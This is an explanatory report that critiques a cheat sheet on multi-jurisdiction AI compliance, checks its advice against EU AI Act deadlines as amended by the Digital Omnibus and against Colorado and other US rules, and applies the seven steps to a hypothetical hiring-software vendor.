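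## What does Gradient Flow tell firms to prepare, and does the advice fit current law?

Gradient Flow's *Cheat Sheet* gives seven steps for teams that sell AI in several countries: map the product's risk in each place, build a "regulatory stack", document from the start, monitor rule changes, design for explainability, talk to regulators early and use regional advantages. Like the rest of the guide, these steps may be Al-Maamari's rather than Lorica's. Most of this is still good advice in December 2026, but the guide's dates are outdated. Its main idea, the regulatory stack, is also harder to build than it sounds because no single jurisdiction is strictest on everything.

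### The European timetable

Gradient Flow tells readers to expect full enforcement of the AI Act by August 2027. That date matched the law at the time but would have misled many of them. *Article 113, EU AI Act*, as first adopted, set 2 August 2027 only for AI in products that already need safety checks, such as medical devices. The duties for hiring tools were due a year earlier, so a vendor of those tools that planned around August 2027 would have missed its deadline.

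The Digital Omnibus then moved both dates. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the duties for hiring tools and other Annex III systems start sixteen months later than planned. The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the original deadline. The EU says it made the change because the technical standards and the national authorities weren't ready.

| Date | What starts to apply |
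|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The bans, and a duty to support staff's understanding of AI (softened in July 2026) |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties of providers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Transparency duties, such as telling people that they are talking to a chatbot |
| 2 December 2026 | Bans on AI that makes sexual images of real people without consent, or child abuse material |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for Annex III systems, including hiring tools |
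| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in regulated products |

National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) warns firms not to treat the delay as a broad pause, and the first four rows show why.

The Omnibus also clarifies a concession for older systems. A vendor that lawfully sells at least one copy of a high-risk system before the deadline can keep selling that system without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. This rewards firms for launching early and then changing little. A hiring tool whose vendor replaces the underlying language model every few months probably won't stay exempt for long. If the customers are public authorities, the exemption ends in August 2030 even if the design stays the same.

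Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models, a year after their duties under the Act began. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The Commission can now also demand information, test a model, and order its provider to restrict or withdraw it. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to the copy of the amended text in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*.

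The Omnibus also makes the AI Office the sole supervisor of most AI systems built on the provider's own model. If OpenAI sold a hiring tool built on its own model, the AI Office could inspect OpenAI's European premises and impose daily penalties until the company complied. A national authority supervises a small vendor that builds on OpenAI's model.

### American law in late 2026

The United States still has no general AI statute. Gradient Flow lists the "Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights" as White House guidance, but the Biden administration published it in October 2022, and the Trump administration was already in office when the guide came out. The Blueprint was never binding, so a firm can leave it out of a compliance plan, though its principles of notice, explanation and human alternatives resemble what some states now require.

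The binding rules come mostly from states and cities. New York City has required bias audits since 2023. In January 2026, Illinois began requiring employers to tell applicants when they use AI in hiring, Texas banned AI systems built to discriminate, and California's SB 53 took effect for developers of the largest models. Connecticut followed on 1 October. Employers there must say in mass-layoff notices whether AI played a part (Mills, 2026, *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*). California's and Colorado's rules on automated decisions start on 1 January 2027. They have "vastly different thresholds" for who must comply (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*).

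Colorado passed a broad AI act in 2024, postponed it from February to June 2026 and then repealed it before it took effect. Its replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), omits the earlier act's risk-management programmes, impact assessments and duty of reasonable care, according to the law firm Davis Polk. It mainly requires vendors to inform employers, and employers to inform the people they reject. Only the attorney general can enforce it, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*. Until 2030, the attorney general must usually give a firm 60 days to fix a problem before taking enforcement action.

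Firms can't be completely sure when Colorado's new AI act will take effect. Elon Musk's xAI sued over the earlier act in April 2026, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) warned that the case could delay the new act. Mills reported in October that enforcement was on hold. But the attorney general adopted final rules on 19 November, according to Staney's *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (2026), so it would be unwise to plan for a delay.

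The federal government has tried to override state laws like this one. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The privacy group EPIC calls Colorado's act a "prime target" of his administration. But an executive order can't repeal a state law, so firms have to comply unless Congress preempts it or a court blocks it.

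The federal government has also taken more control over the most advanced models. An executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to them up to 30 days before release. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. The executive order disclaims any licensing requirement, but Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes the result as licensing in practice. These measures don't directly regulate vendors of hiring software, but a vendor whose product ran on one of the withdrawn models would have needed a replacement for nearly three weeks. None of Gradient Flow's seven steps prepares a firm for losing access to a model.

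### Seven steps for one hiring tool

Suppose a firm in Ohio sells software that scores job applicants out of 100 and includes a chatbot that asks them follow-up questions. The firm built the software on another company's language model. Its customers are a retailer in Germany and a hotel chain in Colorado.

Gradient Flow advises the team to start by classifying the tool as high, medium or low risk in each place. That works for Germany, where the tool is high-risk and the chatbot needs a disclosure. Colorado's law has no tiers and applies if the tool's output materially influences a decision about something like a job, a loan or a home. Under the adopted rules that Staney quotes, the state presumes such influence if the tool produces a score and the employer reviews it before deciding. Listing the product's features and checking each one against the law in each place would be more useful.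 A CV-formatting feature, which the AI Act may exempt, would probably fall outside Colorado's law too.

The team should also look for banned features, but the guide could mislead it about social scoring. Gradient Flow's example of a prohibited system is social scoring "by governments". The Commission's 2021 proposal limited the ban to public authorities, but the final Act covers companies too. If the vendor bought data on applicants' unpaid parking fines and used it to lower their scores for warehouse jobs, it could be breaking the ban, which has applied since February 2025.

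The team then prepares the regulatory stack by identifying the strictest requirements that apply (often the EU's, according to Gradient Flow), building the core product to meet them, and adding components it can configure for each jurisdiction. The core would include logs, bias tests, version records and a way for recruiters to overrule a score. For the Colorado customer, the vendor would add a component that sends each rejected applicant a notice within 30 days, explaining the tool's role and how to ask for human review. An EU baseline wouldn't include this notice, because under the AI Act applicants have to ask for an explanation. Contracts also need local versions, because Colorado voids any clause that makes the vendor or the employer cover liability for the other's discrimination.

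Gradient Flow's third step is to record development decisions, data sources, test methods and performance from the start, and the vendor will need those records within weeks. From January, Colorado will require the vendor to give the hotel chain a description of the tool's intended and harmful uses, the categories of training data, the known limitations, and instructions for monitoring and human review. The vendor must also report material updates, which it can do through public release notes if it alerts the customer to them. The EU's technical file is longer but contains much of the same information, so the team could write one set of documents and extract the Colorado version. Colorado requires firms to keep their records for three years and the AI Act requires the vendor to keep its technical file for ten, so the stricter rule is easy to identify and follow in this case.

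Monitoring rule changes takes more work than Gradient Flow's single sentence on it suggests. In Colorado alone, the vendor would have had to track a new statute in May, draft rules in August, a revised draft in October and final rules in November, six weeks before they apply. Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, asked for at least twelve months on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce. The attorney general's office had offered only to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations", which Crenshaw says gives businesses nothing concrete to plan around. The team could record which rule each component is meant to satisfy, so that it knows what to change when a rule changes.

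A firm should also watch its model supplier and keep a second model tested and ready. In Colorado, switching models is likely to count as a material update that the vendor must report, and in Germany it could end an older system's exemption.

Explainability matters most to the rejected applicant and to whoever reviews the rejection. The applicant is due a plain description of the part the tool played. Colorado's law requires that the reviewer have access to the principal factors behind the score, though not to source code or model weights. A language model can always produce a fluent reason for a score of 62, but that reason may not be what led to the score. It would be safer for the software to rate each job requirement separately and combine the ratings by a fixed formula, so that the reviewer can see which rating was low and check it against the CV. The software should also log what the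 reviewer looked at and for how long, because Staney says an employer needs such evidence to rebut the presumption that the score shaped the decision.

Colorado illustrates why Gradient Flow recommends early contact with regulators. The Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking* page invited informal comments until 13 July and formal ones from August to 26 October. In the August draft, the Attorney General asked the public to help choose between two legal tests, according to Fisher Phillips' *Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI-Assisted Hiring and Employment Decisions*. Crenshaw acknowledges that the revised draft contained constructive changes after a first round of comments, although the Chamber didn't get its delay. A small vendor would probably have had to rely on a trade association to take part. In Germany, it could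 ask the AI Act service desk a specific question, such as whether a new feature makes the tool high-risk, as artificialintelligenceact.eu suggests for complex cases.

The last step, using regional advantages, helps this vendor least. Gradient Flow recommends regulatory sandboxes for early testing, particularly in the UK. The vendor has no British customers, and a British trial wouldn't exempt it from any German duty. Each EU country must have a sandbox running by 2 August 2027, but one that opens that day would leave only four months before the hiring duties begin.

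The table shows when the main duties begin for the vendor or its customers. Existing law applies throughout, including EU data protection law, which restricts the use of software alone to reject people.

| Task | Germany | Colorado | When to do it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove banned features, such as emotion recognition | In force | Not in this act | Now |
| Tell applicants that the chatbot is a machine | In force | A separate chatbot law may apply from 1 January 2027 | Now |
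| Tell applicants that a tool influences the decision | 2 December 2027 | 1 January 2027 | Now |
| Give employers instructions and known limitations | 2 December 2027 | 1 January 2027 | Now |
| Send rejected applicants an explanation unasked | Not in the AI Act | 1 January 2027 | Now, for Colorado |
| Test for bias | 2 December 2027 | Not in this act, but discrimination law applies | Early |
| Conformity assessment, CE mark, registration | 2 December 2027 | None | When the standards are ready |

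### Is it worth building to the strictest rules?

The events of 2026 are ample reason to doubt the value of preparing early. A vendor that finished its EU preparations by August was sixteen months early, had no standards to define how much was enough, and may have to redo part of the work. Firms that prepared early for Colorado's 2024 act fared worse. The law firm Baker Botts advises them to check whether their programmes still fit. A firm that sold only in Colorado and built an impact-assessment process for that act no longer has a legal reason to run it.

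Some rules are also hard to reconcile. To test whether its scores disadvantage an ethnic group, the vendor needs data on applicants' ethnicity, which EU data protection law normally stops it from using. The Omnibus now lets vendors and employers use such data for bias testing, but only if other data, including synthetic data, won't do. They must also keep the data from other parties and delete it once they have corrected the bias. If the vendor expands to New York City, it can't apply the stricter rule everywhere, because the city requires an independent auditor to compare selection rates by race, and the EU limits what outsiders may see. Keeping everything for ten years would also break the EU's deletion rule.

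Still, the vendor in the example would lose less than the sceptic expects. An impact assessment written for Colorado's repealed act would be a good start on the risk management that the EU will require. Bias tests are worth running whatever the deadline, since a German or American applicant can already sue over discrimination. Some of the paperwork is also part of ordinary engineering. Artificialintelligenceact.eu describes an IT company that sells a chatbot platform built on GPT-4 and concluded that the heavier duties didn't apply to it. The company kept technical documentation anyway, partly because its developers should have had it regardless. Adding logs and version records after two years of sales would cost far more than including them at the start, and the team couldn't recover results from tests it hadn't run.

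So the advice holds up if a firm looks for the strictest version of each duty rather than the strictest country. The Ohio vendor should begin with what Colorado requires in January, and write those documents so that it can expand them into the EU file. It can run its bias tests in 2027, while there is still time to fix any problems. The conformity assessment can wait for the standards, as long as the vendor checks every few months whether they are ready.
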